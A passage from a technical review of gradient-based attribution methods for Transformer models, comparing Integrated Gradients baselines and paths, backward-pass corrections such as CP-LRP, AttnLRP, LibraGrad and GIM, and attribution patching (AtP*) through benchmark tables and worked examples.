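| Gradient × input | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| IG | 0.248 | 0.251 | 0.445 |
| Discretized IG | 0.310 | 0.310 | 0.384 |
| Sequential IG | | 0.466 | 0.473 |

The repeat with the padding baseline reproduced the original result almost exactly. DIG had higher comprehensiveness than IG in all nine combinations of the three models and three datasets. When the mask was the baseline, IG scored higher in all nine. Gradient × input uses no baseline, and its unchanged score suggests that the test itself stayed the same.

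Enguehard concludes that the discreteness of words matters less than Sanyal and Ren believed. The results support this, at least for these models, since changing the baseline raised IG's comprehensiveness by 0.194, about three times the gain from changing the path with a padding baseline. DIG's earlier advantage may have come largely from making up for a poor baseline.

The reversal also weakens the evidence for UDIG. Sinha Roy and Kundu report a comprehensiveness of 0.389 for UDIG on the same task, against 0.248 for IG. But UDIG used a mask baseline, while the IG figures on SST-2 are identical to those Sanyal and Ren obtained with padding. Enguehard's figure for plain IG with a mask baseline is 0.445, which is higher than UDIG's. Plain IG with a mask baseline also scores higher on the other five combinations of model and film-review dataset that both papers cover, although their IMDB samples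 differed. A fair test of UDIG's path would use the same baseline for every method.

On SST-2 with DistilBERT, SIG's comprehensiveness barely depended on the baseline, as expected, since SIG changes only one word in an otherwise normal sentence. On IMDB with RoBERTa, however, its comprehensiveness was 0.291 with padding and 0.404 with the mask. SIG beat IG on comprehensiveness in seven of the nine combinations with the mask, mostly by small margins, and in all nine with padding, by large margins.

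All of these models are BERT-style encoders that classify the sentiment of English text. It is unknown whether gains like those from the mask baseline are possible in models that generate text, which have to use the kinds of baseline with which IG performed worst here.

### More steps do not make the scores more faithful

The standard advice for IG is to add steps until the scores sum to the difference in output between the text and the baseline. The gap between that sum and the difference is called the completeness error. Enguehard's results for BERT on SST-2, with the fully masked text as the baseline, show that adding steps can barely change the ranking of words.

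| Method | Steps | Completeness error | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 50 | 0.304 | 0.345 | 0.352 |
| IG | 250 | 0.055 | 0.352 | 0.355 |
| Sequential IG | 10 | 4.93 | 0.373 | 0.322 |
| Sequential IG | 50 | 4.82 | 0.392 | 0.312 |

Using five times as many steps cut IG's error by more than 80 percent but barely raised comprehensiveness and made sufficiency slightly worse. SIG had by far the largest error but the best results on both deletion measures. For sentences of about 25 words, SIG with 10 steps takes as much computation as IG with 250, so the amount of computation does not explain the difference between those two rows.

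Adding points usually reduces the error, but Sanyal and Ren found that it increased the error for DIG, where more points make the path visit more anchors and so change its route. Three rounds of inserting midpoints between the existing points reduced the error from 4.9 to 1.9 percent, but worsened the log-odds from −1.259 to −1.181. On the same model and dataset, Sinha Roy and Kundu report a median error of 33 percent for DIG and 25 percent for UDIG. The two papers may calculate the percentage differently, but by Sinha Roy and Kundu's figures, neither method comes close to completeness in practice.

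The completeness error is still a useful check on the numerical integration, but once it is small, adding steps only gives a more accurate estimate of the integral defined by the baseline and the path.

### The case for IG

IG's defenders start from its axioms. Apollo Research notes that the axioms people agree on most single out a class of methods rather than one method. These are the path attributions, which integrate gradients along some path from the baseline to the input. Symmetry, which requires equal treatment of interchangeable inputs, then selects the straight line. For f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ between (0, 0) and (1, 1), a path that raises x₁ first gives it no credit, because the derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, which is still zero. x₂ gets all the credit, although the two inputs play the same role. The straight path gives each ½.

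This is an advantage over the alternatives. Any replacement for IG has to give up one of these properties, and SIG, for example, gives up a meaningful total. But the argument holds for any baseline, and the axioms don't determine which one to use. Two coordinates of an embedding are also practically never interchangeable in a trained language model, so symmetry gives little reason to think a straight line suits that model. Completeness and linearity, which help to single out IG, are also the two properties that Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem depends on.

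Experiments provide better support for IG. On SST-2 with DistilBERT, IG with a mask baseline had about four times the comprehensiveness of gradient × input. In the 2025 workshop paper *Integrated Gradients Provides Faithful Language Model Attributions for In-Context Learning*, Datta, Wang and colleagues studied prompts that teach a model a task through examples. They report that IG reliably captures how much each example influences the prediction. Later examples generally got higher scores, which matches the bias toward later positions that researchers had found with gradient-free methods. They also found that IG works better with some prompt formats than with others.

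Agreement on a positional bias is weaker evidence than it may appear, because a method that always favored the end of a prompt would also agree with a model that really did so. Sun studied how explanations reflect a model's use of supplied passages and found that different methods showed opposing positional biases. He warns that such a preference can come from the model, the explanation method, or both.

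*Can Input Attributions Interpret the Inductive Reasoning Process* (2024) used a stricter test, in which the right answer is known in advance. In its tasks, most of the examples fit more than one rule and a single example determines which rule applies, so a faithful attribution should give that example the highest score. Gradient-based methods generally did worse at this as the models grew larger. The two papers test different things, since an example can influence a prediction without being the one that identifies the task. Together they suggest that IG can track the influence of examples in some prompts but may still fail to identify the decisive one.

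### Integrated Gradients layer by layer

IG needs only a differentiable function between two points, so it can also attribute the variables of one hidden layer to those of another. Three methods from 2026 apply it inside the network, each to answer a different question.

Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026), in *LIG*, look at the flow of information within a single layer. A layer's output is a set of vectors, whereas IG explains a single number, so they explain how far each output vector moves from its baseline value:

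‖uⱼ(α) − uⱼ(0)‖

where uⱼ(α) is the output vector for token j at a fraction α of the way along the path. They first use IG to find how much each input token contributes to each attention head's output, and then how much each head contributes to the layer's final output. Multiplying the two and adding up over the heads gives the contribution of one token to another. They compare this with the result of applying IG to the whole layer at once. If the decomposition is sound, the two should match.

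On BERT and 1,700 sentences of newspaper text, how closely the two sets of contributions matched depended more on the baseline for attention than on the baseline for the feed-forward part. Switching the feed-forward baseline between the two best options changed the distance between the sets by at most about 0.001. The smallest distance, 0.214, came from using the target token's own vector as the baseline for every token. This choice also sets the token's contribution to itself to zero in both sets, so part of the agreement is automatic. With a zero baseline for the whole layer, the smallest distance was 0.769, but Suzuki and colleagues caution that distances with different whole-layer baselines are not comparable. The test measures whether IG is consistent within a layer, not whether the contributions explain the model's prediction.

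Nguyen (2026), in *IG-Lens*, asks at which layer a model settles on the next token. The method takes the vector at each chosen layer and applies the model's final normalization, output matrix and softmax to it, as if the network ended there. This gives a provisional probability p for the token. IG-Lens then integrates the gradient of p from one chosen layer's vector to the next, and credits the result to the later layer. The credits add up to the whole change in probability:

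Σⱼ [p(hⱼ) − p(hⱼ₋₁)] = p(final layer) − p(baseline)

As the bracket shows, the integral equals a difference between two provisional probabilities. The default version of IG-Lens therefore computes no gradients and is complete with any number of steps. The same simplification applies in SIG, because when a path changes only one thing at a time, its total is the difference between the values before and after the change.

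Nguyen illustrates the method with Llama-3.2-1B, which answered that the capital of Vietnam is Hanoi. For the word "capital", the probability had risen by 0.959 by layer 12, the first layer in the table of results. For "anoi", the second piece of "Hanoi", the last layer alone contributed 0.59. A layer's credit can also be negative, as it was for layer 14 on "capital" (−0.081). These credits depend on which layers the user includes, because each layer's credit includes all changes since the previous chosen layer. They also leave out a layer's indirect contribution through later attention and feed-forward blocks. Nguyen checked that the sums are exact but has not yet tested whether the credits identify the layers that matter. He proposes disabling those layers and measuring how much the probability falls.

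Mersha and Kalita (2026), in *Explainable AI*, score input tokens with Context-Aware Layer-wise IG, which runs IG from a zero baseline at every layer, with 50 steps each. The method multiplies the normalized token scores by the gradients of the output with respect to the attention weights, averages over the heads, and adds an identity matrix to represent the residual connection. It then multiplies the matrices across all layers. These operations do not preserve IG's completeness, and Mersha and Kalita claim only approximate conservation. With 12 layers, each text requires about 600 forward and backward passes.

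On film reviews, the method agreed more closely than IG with the words that human annotators had marked, which is evidence of plausibility. Mersha and Kalita tested faithfulness only on images, by inserting or deleting the highest-scoring patches first. The area under the model's confidence curve was 0.617 for insertion (higher is better) and 0.215 for deletion (lower is better), compared with 0.473 and 0.346 for IG. An LRP variant that also uses attention gradients scored 0.567 and 0.237, much closer to the method's results than IG, so much of the advantage over IG may come from the attention gradients rather than from running IG at every layer.

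## Correcting the backward pass

Another way to handle the layers that break completeness is to edit the model's derivatives. The forward pass runs as usual, so the output does not change. In the backward pass, the method treats some quantities as constants or scales some gradients, then computes gradient × input with the edited gradient. This takes one backward pass, whereas Integrated Gradients (IG) takes about 50 and requires choosing a path. However, the edited gradient is no longer the gradient of the function the model computes, so networks that compute the same function may get different scores.

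Four edits make up most of these methods:

- freezing the denominator of LayerNorm or RMSNorm
- freezing the attention weights, or the gate inside GELU and SiLU
- halving the gradient wherever two input-dependent quantities multiply, so that each factor gets half the score
- taking the softmax derivative at a higher temperature, which means dividing the attention scores by a number above 1 and so flattening the weights

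Ali and colleagues freeze the normalization denominator and the attention weights. Their method is usually called CP-LRP, for conservative propagation, though some papers call it AliLRP or TransformerLRP. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) instead lets score flow through the attention weights and halves it at each product. LibraGrad, by Mehri and colleagues, freezes attention but halves the gradient at gated layers. Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), by Edin and colleagues, adds the higher softmax temperature.

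| Layer | CP-LRP | AttnLRP | LibraGrad | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LayerNorm, RMSNorm | Denominator frozen | Denominator frozen | Denominator frozen | Denominator frozen |
| Attention weights × values | Weights frozen | Halved | Weights frozen | Halved |
| Softmax | No score | Ordinary derivative | No score | Derivative at temperature 2 |
| Queries × keys | No score | Halved | No score | Halved |
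| GELU, SiLU | Ordinary derivative | Gate frozen | Gate frozen | Ordinary derivative |
| Product in a gated layer | Not covered | Halved | Halved | Halved |

The AttnLRP column is that method's rules written in gradient terms. For example, the AttnLRP rule for GELU and SiLU passes the output's score to the input unchanged. Freezing the gate has the same effect, because z times a constant gate is linear in z.

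Most of this takes only a few changes to a model's code. Deep-learning libraries have a function, often named `detach`, that returns its argument unchanged but has a derivative of zero:

```
normalization:  y = (x - mean(x)) / detach(sqrt(var(x) + eps))
attention:      y = detach(softmax(q·k / sqrt(d))) · v
SiLU:           y = z * detach(sigmoid(z))
gated product:  p = a * b
                y = 0.5 * p + detach(0.5 * p)
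token score:    sum over dimensions of x * gradient(f, x)
```

The line for the gated product still returns p, but only half of p is differentiated, so each factor receives half the gradient. Ali and colleagues note that their version runs at least as fast as ordinary gradient × input because it computes fewer derivatives.

Freezing restores the total because it makes each layer linear in the remaining variables. With the attention weights, denominators and gates held constant, a Transformer without gated products is a linear function of its embeddings plus bias terms, and gradient × input accounts for its output just as it does for a ReLU network's. The scores are exact for a model in which the frozen quantities keep their original values when the input changes. Setting a token's embedding to zero in that model would reduce the output by exactly that token's score. The real model would recompute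 the frozen quantities, and the method does not limit how much they would change.

### Freeze one factor or split the score

Mehri and colleagues prove that the backward pass through a product can be corrected in more than one way if both factors are FullGrad-complete, meaning that each factor's input and bias terms add up to its value. One can multiply the gradient through one factor by a and the gradient through the other by b, and the product's terms will add up to its value whenever a + b = 1. If only one factor is complete, the other has to be frozen (treated as a constant).

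In a SwiGLU layer, both branches are complete once LibraGrad freezes the gate inside SiLU, so each can take half of the attribution. The SwiGLU unit from the earlier example, which had an output of 1.46 but a gradient × input total of 3.32, now gives 0.73 to each branch. Attention weights come from a softmax, which is not complete, so LibraGrad freezes them and passes all of the attribution through the values.

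A split of 0.9 and 0.1 would also give the right total, so the theorem does not require equal halves. Achtibat and colleagues defend the equal split with the Shapley value. With a baseline of zero, a product is zero unless all its factors are present, so the N factors are interchangeable and each gets a 1/N share.

AttnLRP also has to get score through the softmax, because it aims to score queries and keys as well as values. With R for the score at each point, its rule is

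R(sᵢ) = sᵢ · [R(aᵢ) − aᵢ Σⱼ R(aⱼ)]

where s is an attention score and a an attention weight. This looks like a new rule, but it is ordinary gradient × input. If gⱼ is the derivative of the output with respect to weight aⱼ, then R(aⱼ) = aⱼgⱼ, and substituting this gives sᵢ times the usual softmax gradient. So AttnLRP edits what surrounds the softmax and leaves the softmax as it was.

The attention head from the earlier example shows the difference. It reads from tokens with contents 4 and 0, has attention scores 1.1 and 0, and outputs 3.

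| Method | Score through the values | Score through queries and keys | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 3 | 1.65 | 4.65 |
| CP-LRP, LibraGrad | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| AttnLRP | 1.5 | 0.41 | 1.91 |

AttnLRP leaves 1.09 of the 3 unassigned, which Achtibat and colleagues accept. A softmax over N tokens gives each a weight of 1/N even when all the attention scores are zero, and they treat this default weight as a hidden bias that absorbs the missing score. So AttnLRP conserves the total at products and normalization layers but not at the softmax, although descriptions of LRP often present conservation as its defining property.

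Enforcing conservation at the softmax is worse. An attention score can be zero while its weight is positive. If a rule still passes some of the weight's credit to that score, the next step back must divide the credit among the query–key products that sum to the score, in proportion to their values. Their sum is zero, so the shares diverge. Achtibat and colleagues tried two older LRP rules of this kind on Llama 2 7B with one prompt. The token attributions reached magnitudes of 10¹⁵, while those of AttnLRP and CP-LRP stayed between −4 and 4.

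All the rules come from one framework, in which each layer is replaced by a first-order Taylor expansion. The expansion needs a reference point, which is zero for normalization layers and the actual input for the softmax. The leftover term is also dropped or redistributed in one case and kept in the other. Each choice has reasons, mostly numerical, but the framework leaves enough freedom that it could have justified other rules too, so the case for these particular ones has to come from experiments.

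### Normalization or products

How much each edit contributes depends heavily on the model. On SST-2 film reviews, Ali and colleagues' two edits together raised the score on their word-adding test from 0.847 to 0.908. Freezing attention alone gave 0.855 and freezing LayerNorm alone gave 0.907, so nearly all the gain on this task came from freezing LayerNorm.

In recent language models, the products matter more. Edin and colleagues started with the complete GIM and undid one edit at a time. The table gives comprehensiveness (higher is better) on FEVER, a dataset of claims to check against Wikipedia text.

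| Version of GIM | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.2 1B | Llama-3.2 3B | Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Qwen-2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Denominator not frozen | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Products not halved | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Ordinary softmax derivative | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

Averaged over these five models and the study's six datasets, undoing the halving lowers comprehensiveness by 0.30, unfreezing the denominator lowers it by 0.12, and returning to the ordinary softmax derivative lowers it by 0.01. The higher temperature, GIM's main innovation, therefore adds very little to comprehensiveness. It does slightly more for sufficiency, which worsens by about 0.03 on average without it.

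The earlier example suggests why the effect is modest. It had two redundant tokens with attention scores of 10 and a third token with a score of 0. Gradient × input attributed 0.0001 to each redundant score, while IG attributed 0.17. At temperature 2, the third token's weight rises from about 0.00002 to 0.003, which raises the attribution of each redundant score to at most 0.017. That upper limit is more than a hundred times the original gradient × input value but only a tenth of IG's.

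Removing an edit often improves GIM on the two Qwen models, although Edin and colleagues write that it rarely does so. With Qwen-2.5 3B, unfreezing the denominator raised comprehensiveness on five of the six datasets, including from 0.63 to 0.81 on HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset. Sufficiency also worsened on five of the six, so the two deletion measures give conflicting results on whether freezing the denominator, the most widely shared edit, helps this model.

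Achtibat and colleagues started with CP-LRP on every layer and switched one kind of layer at a time to the AttnLRP rules. CP-LRP had no rule for gated layers, so they extended it by freezing the nonlinear branch and sending all the score through the other branch. For each text, they replaced tokens with zero embeddings, once from highest score to lowest and once from lowest to highest, and measured the area between the two resulting curves of the model's logit, where a larger area is better.

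| Rules, on Llama 2 7B | IMDB reviews | Wikipedia, next word |
|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP on all layers | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP on attention | 2.09 | 9.49 |
| AttnLRP on gated layers too | 2.50 | 10.93 |

About half of the improvement comes from the feed-forward layers, although the method is named after attention. Freezing a whole branch of a gated layer discards the branch's entire contribution, and splitting the score restores it.

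Mixtral 8x7B contains another kind of product, because it weights the outputs of several feed-forward "experts" with a softmax. Achtibat and colleagues asked it questions from SQuAD v2, where the answer appears in a supplied passage, and checked whether the highest-scored token belonged to the answer. It did 50 percent of the time with CP-LRP, 70 percent with the AttnLRP rules on attention, 78 percent with gated layers added, and 96 percent with the expert softmax included. On Flan-T5-XL, which has only standard attention and ungated feed-forward layers, the figure rose from about 90 to 94 percent. This is a test of plausibility, since a model could use other parts of the passage to find the answer, but the results fit the pattern in the deletion tests, where freezing products harms attributions more in models that contain more of them.

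### How the repaired methods compare on language models

The FEVER results for seven language models show how unreliable the uncorrected methods are. Edin and colleagues replaced tokens with the embedding of a space, one after another from the highest score to the lowest, and averaged the fractional drop in the output. DeepLIFT, described in the first section, uses ratios of changes.

| Model | Gradient × input | IG | DeepLIFT | AttnLRP | GIM |
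|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.03 | 0.47 | 0.12 | – | 0.42 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.20 | – | 0.39 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.39 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

IG ranges from 0.03 to 0.54, and a user cannot predict from a model's family or size where in that range it will fall. AttnLRP stays between 0.60 and 0.75 on the five models for which an implementation existed. This narrower range may matter more in practice than the higher average, because a user explaining a new model usually has no benchmark for it.

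GIM has an advantage in this test because its scores multiply the edited gradient by the difference between a token's embedding and that of a space, and the test also replaces tokens with spaces. The advantage is probably small, since AttnLRP does about as well with an implicit baseline of zero. Edin and colleagues also chose the temperature using Gemma-2 2B on FEVER and HateXplain, so that model's results on those two datasets are not independent of the tuning. Even so, IG beats GIM on FEVER with that model.

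GIM has higher comprehensiveness than AttnLRP in 17 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset where both ran (five models, six datasets), and AttnLRP is higher in 9, with 4 ties. Most of the gaps are a few hundredths. Such small gaps are expected from the table of edits, because GIM with the ordinary softmax derivative is the same as AttnLRP apart from the choice of baseline and the treatment of SiLU. In the ablation, this version of GIM has FEVER scores of 0.60, 0.76, 0.62 and 0.66 on the Llama-3.2 and Qwen models, all within 0.02 of AttnLRP's.

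The comparison also shows that GIM fails on Qwen-2.5 1.5B because of its higher temperature, which flattens the softmax. On FEVER, GIM reaches 0.51 with this model and AttnLRP 0.61, while GIM without the higher temperature reaches 0.62. Removing the temperature raises the model's comprehensiveness on five of the six datasets and improves its sufficiency on five of the six. Edin and colleagues do not explain why the higher temperature hurts this model and not the 3-billion-parameter version from the same family, where removing it usually makes the results worse.

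Edin and colleagues describe their solution as naive and name an assumption that could fail. The higher temperature is meant to approximate the effect of several attention scores changing together. It treats every change to the input as if it moved all the competing scores at once, but some changes move only one. Determining which scores a change would affect is hard because the number of routes through the model grows exponentially with depth.

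Halving has a similar weakness, which they also point out. It correctly estimates the effect of removing a component when that component feeds both factors equally. Suppose instead that one component writes only the part of the vector that the query reads, giving a query of 12, and another writes only the part that the key reads, giving a key of 15. Removing either component lowers the product by 180, but halving assigns 90 to each. These scores are fine as shares of a total, but they are half the actual effect of removing either component.

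### Vision models

For image models, an edit to the linear layers makes a bigger difference than anything done to attention. Linear layers already conserve the score, but in deep vision Transformers large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, and dividing by the small remainder makes the map noisy. Achtibat and colleagues use an older LRP rule that adds extra weight to the contributions that agree in sign with the layer's output. For a positive output z built from contributions zᵢ, input i receives the share

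(zᵢ + γ · max(zᵢ, 0)) / (z + γ · Σₖ max(zₖ, 0))

If the contributions are 5 and −4, the output is 1 and the ordinary shares equal the contributions. At γ = 0.25, the shares shrink to 2.78 and −1.78, which still add up to 1.

On the vision Transformer ViT-B-16, the area between the two deletion curves was 2.53 for CP-LRP, 6.06 for CP-LRP with this γ rule, and 6.19 for AttnLRP with it. Gradient × input reached 0.80, IG 1.54, and KernelSHAP, which ran 2,000 altered copies of each image through the model, 4.71. Letting score into the attention weights thus added 0.13, while the γ rule added 3.53. Achtibat and colleagues recommend freezing attention on such models when speed matters. The rule also requires choosing γ. They searched over settings for different kinds of layer and warn that the best ones may not carry over to other models. Language models did not need the rule, as their scores had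 little visible noise.

On images, too, LibraGrad does best when combined with another technique. Mehri and colleagues applied it to eight attribution methods on ViT-B and four image datasets. They hid patches in order from highest score to lowest and measured how much the model's accuracy fell. The table shows four of the methods. GenAtt and AttCAT combine gradients with attention weights, and FullGrad+ sums the gradient × input scores for every layer's input and for all the biases.

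| Method | Average, ordinary gradient | Average, LibraGrad | X-rays, ordinary gradient | X-rays, LibraGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 37.0 | 38.1 | 25.5 | 21.6 |
| GenAtt | 53.4 | 55.2 | 30.0 | 30.1 |
| AttCAT | 49.4 | 61.8 | 31.1 | 40.9 |
| FullGrad+ | 48.1 | 62.8 | 32.8 | 43.2 |

On average, a random order scores 26.9 and IG with 50 steps scores 36.6. LibraGrad raised the score in 30 of the 32 combinations of method and dataset, sometimes only slightly. It made no difference in one, and in the other, gradient × input on X-rays, it lowered the score from 25.5 to 21.6, a large drop given that a random order scores 15.1 there. Mehri and colleagues describe the improvement as universal, which is nearly right over so many combinations. But the theory is about gradient × input, and correcting that method gained only 1.1 points on average.

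FullGrad+ scores 48.1 without any correction, ten points more than corrected gradient × input. Summing evidence from every layer therefore seems to matter more for ranking patches than correcting the gradient, although the correction also improves FullGrad+ considerably. Corrected FullGrad+ scores best, but its scores do not sum to the output, which is the property that motivated the correction. In a corrected network without biases, the scores at each of the L layers sum to the output, so the FullGrad+ scores sum to L times the output.

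AttnLRP averages 40.6 in this benchmark, below the raw attention weights at 43.1. In the AttnLRP paper's own test on a very similar model, however, it came first, narrowly ahead of CP-LRP with the γ rule and well ahead of the earlier methods. The γ settings and the way each benchmark hides patches may explain some of the difference. In each of these studies, the method being introduced scores best, so the comparisons are better evidence that editing the gradient helps than that any one set of edits is best.

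### What frozen attention leaves out

An attention head at the last token can continue the prompt "Anna lives in Oslo and Ben lives in Rome. Ben lives in" by copying "Rome" from the first sentence. With attention frozen, that "Rome" gets the credit for what the head copied. The second "Ben" gets none for directing the head there, because its influence runs through queries and keys, even though changing it to "Anna" would change the answer to "Oslo".

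Freezing attention thus shows which information moved but takes the routing as given. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (2025) has the same limitation on a larger scale. It graphs how learned features inside a language model affect one another for a given prompt, freezing the attention weights and normalization denominators so that these effects are linear and easy to add up. The graphs therefore cannot show why a head attended where it did, which the paper lists as a limitation. For a prompt like the one about Ben, they would leave out the main step, which is finding the right token.

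The obvious remedy is to let score through the softmax, and this helped on Llama 2. Applying the AttnLRP rules to the attention layers instead of freezing them accounted for the rise from 7.85 to 9.49 on Wikipedia text. On the Everest prompt, CP-LRP put much of its score on the marker that opens the text, while AttnLRP gave the most to the token with the correct height. One heat map is weak evidence, but models often attend heavily to the opening marker regardless of the text, and a method that treats the attention pattern as fixed cannot discount it.

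However, this remedy is limited by the softmax derivative. If the head in the example is saturated, the derivative is small, and AttnLRP gives the second "Ben" hardly more credit for the routing than CP-LRP does. Achtibat et al. note that in such a head, the score flows through the values, much as in CP-LRP. The derivative can still be wrong when it is not small, and You et al. found that on BERT, frozen attention agrees better with leave-one-out (LOO).

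A user who wants to know why a head attended to "Rome" can also explain the attention score separately from the model's output, because the score is a differentiable function of the input, just like a logit. This avoids the softmax, but it requires knowing which heads to examine, and a large model has hundreds or thousands of them.

### The order of multiplication

Equal splitting can give different attributions for the same function depending on the order in which a network multiplies its inputs, and no choice of temperature or baseline would fix this. You et al. show this with x₁x₂x₃ at (2, 3, 4), where the output is 24. If the network multiplies x₁ and x₂ first, equal splitting gives 12 to x₃ and 12 to the product x₁x₂, which it then splits into 6 for x₁ and 6 for x₂. If the network multiplies x₂ and x₃ first, x₁ gets 12 and the other two get 6 each.

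| Method | x₁ = 2 | x₂ = 3 | x₃ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, (x₁x₂)x₃ | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Equal split, x₁(x₂x₃) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| IG from zero | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| LOO | 24 | 24 | 24 |

The two networks compute the same function, so AttnLRP violates implementation invariance. Researchers already knew that LRP in general violates it, but earlier counterexamples relied on rearranged ReLUs or batch normalization, while this one uses the operation that attention is built from.

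A defender of the rule can answer that the grouping causes the problem. Achtibat and colleagues state the rule for any number of factors, so treating a three-way product as a single step gives 8 to each factor, the same as IG. In an ordinary Transformer, the softmax between the two products also prevents regrouping. The objection to the rule therefore matters in practice mainly for linear attention, which drops the softmax and needs less compute. There (QKᵀ)V and Q(KᵀV) are equal, and programmers pick whichever is faster.

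You et al. direct this objection at AttnLRP, but it also applies to freezing. If the product 2 × 3 is written as a weight of 2 times a value of 3 and the weight is frozen, the value receives all 6 units of attribution. If the labels are swapped, the 2 receives all 6 instead. The effect of any edit to the backward pass depends on how the forward pass is written. This may be acceptable for attention, because engineers and researchers already think of the weights as routing and the values as content, though nobody can confirm that view of their roles from the function alone.

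To measure the effect, You et al. trained small linear-attention networks on handwritten digits shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels. The two versions shared their weights and differed only in the order of multiplication, and both were 85 percent accurate. For each image, the researchers correlated the two versions' pixel scores with each other and with leave-one-out (LOO) scores, computed by setting one pixel at a time to zero.

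| Method | Agreement between the two versions | Agreement with LOO |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 1.00 | −0.37 |
| AttnLRP | 0.79 | 0.07 and −0.07 |

AttnLRP's scores change noticeably with the order, and they have little relation to LOO in either order. IG necessarily passes the invariance test perfectly because it depends only on the function, but it tends to rank pixels in the opposite direction from LOO. An attribution that depends only on the function can therefore still be a poor guide to the effect of removing a pixel.

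The −0.37 is hard to interpret. You and colleagues do not explain the negative sign, and a step in their procedure could contribute to it. They divide each map by the sum of its scores before comparing maps, and dividing by a negative sum reverses the sign of every score in the map and therefore the sign of the correlation. The network is also a toy model with one layer and no softmax. These problems do not affect the invariance result, which follows from the arithmetic.

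You et al. suggest applying a single rule to a larger block of the attention computation instead of one rule per product. Similarly, engineers merge batch normalization into the preceding layer of a convolutional network before running LRP, so that equivalent networks become identical. The softmax makes this harder for attention, and You et al. leave the design of such a rule to future work.

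## Gradients as estimates of interventions inside the model

Gradient attribution can also score the attention heads and neurons inside a model, and the connections between them. A head's score, for example, estimates how much the model's answer would change if the head's output were overwritten. The estimate takes little compute, and researchers can check its accuracy by overwriting the output, running the rest of the model as usual and measuring the change.

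*Activation patching* is the standard way to make the measurement. It needs a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behavior of interest, and a corrupted prompt that differs in some detail. In a popular test called indirect object identification (IOI), the clean prompt might be "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave a ball to", which a good model continues with "Anna". Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, corrupt such prompts by changing the second mention of the giver to a third name, so that the model has little reason to prefer Anna to Tom. Let L measure the behavior, for instance as the logit of "Anna" minus the logit of "Tom", and let n(x) be the activation of component n on prompt x. The effect of patching n is

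I(n) = L(x, with n set to n(x′)) − L(x)

where x is the clean prompt and x′ the corrupted one. Every component requires its own run of the model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations in the language model Chinchilla 70B on a single prompt of 1,024 tokens.

*Attribution patching* estimates all these effects at once with a first-order formula:

Î(n) = (n(x′) − n(x)) · ∂L/∂n, with the gradient taken on the clean prompt

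Two forward passes give the activations and one backward pass gives the gradients. Hanna and colleagues point out that this is essentially gradient × input with a baseline, applied to internal activations.

### A good estimate and a bad one

Suppose an attention head attends to two tokens with values 1 and 0, so its output equals its attention weight on the first token, and L is that output. The weight depends only on the first token's attention score minus the second's, and patching the first token's key changes this difference.

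| Lead on the clean prompt | Lead after patching | Measured change | Gradient on the clean prompt | Estimated change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.122 | 0.235 | −0.118 |
| 6 | −2 | −0.878 | 0.0025 | −0.020 |

The softmax is nearly straight between leads of 0.5 and 0, so the first estimate is within 4 percent of the measured change. At a lead of 6 the softmax is saturated and its slope is almost zero, so the second estimate is about 45 times too small.

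The accuracy of the estimate also depends on the direction of the patch. Denoising puts the clean activation into the corrupted run, and noising does the opposite. In the second row, denoising raises the output by 0.878. The gradient on the corrupted prompt, where the lead is −2, is 0.105, so the estimate is 8 × 0.105 = 0.84. The estimate would be worse if the corrupted prompt were the one that saturated the softmax. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) uses denoising. Kramár and colleagues mostly used noising. They found that their improved method did notably worse at denoising on IOI prompts, and they could not explain why.

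### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues rank components by estimated effect, then actually patch only the top ones. An inflated estimate leads to one extra run, but they may miss an important component if its estimate is near zero. They found two common causes of such misses and named the method that corrects for them AtP\*.

One cause is the saturation in the example. AtP\* addresses this by recomputing the attention weights exactly for each patched query or key and multiplying the change in these weights by the gradient with respect to them. The gradient then approximates only the steps after the softmax. In the second row of the table those steps are linear, so the result, −0.878, is exact. Applying this method to all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

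The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output, through the residual stream, and its indirect effect, through later layers. Suppose the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, so the total is 0.10. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 10 percent, the estimate becomes 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true value. AtP\* therefore repeats the backward pass once for each of the L layers, blocking the gradient through that layer each time. It then adds up the absolute values of the L estimates and divides by L − 1.

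In a 12-layer model where the indirect effect runs through a single later layer, blocking that layer gives 1.00, blocking any of ten others gives 0.01, and blocking the component's own layer gives zero. The result is (1.00 + 10 × 0.01)/11 = 0.10, which matches the true effect exactly only by coincidence, since the method is meant only to keep such components from falling out of the ranking.

Kramár and colleagues tested AtP\* on Pythia language models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. The prompts covered IOI, the countries of cities, the choice between "a" and "an", and a random pair of text snippets. They counted the forward passes needed to find and confirm the components with the largest true effects. Plain attribution patching needed fewer passes than every alternative, such as patching random groups of components, and AtP\* generally needed fewer still. For attention components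 in the 12-billion-parameter model on the city prompts, most of the improvement came from the softmax correction. The correction for cancellation helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because different prompts produce different cancellations.

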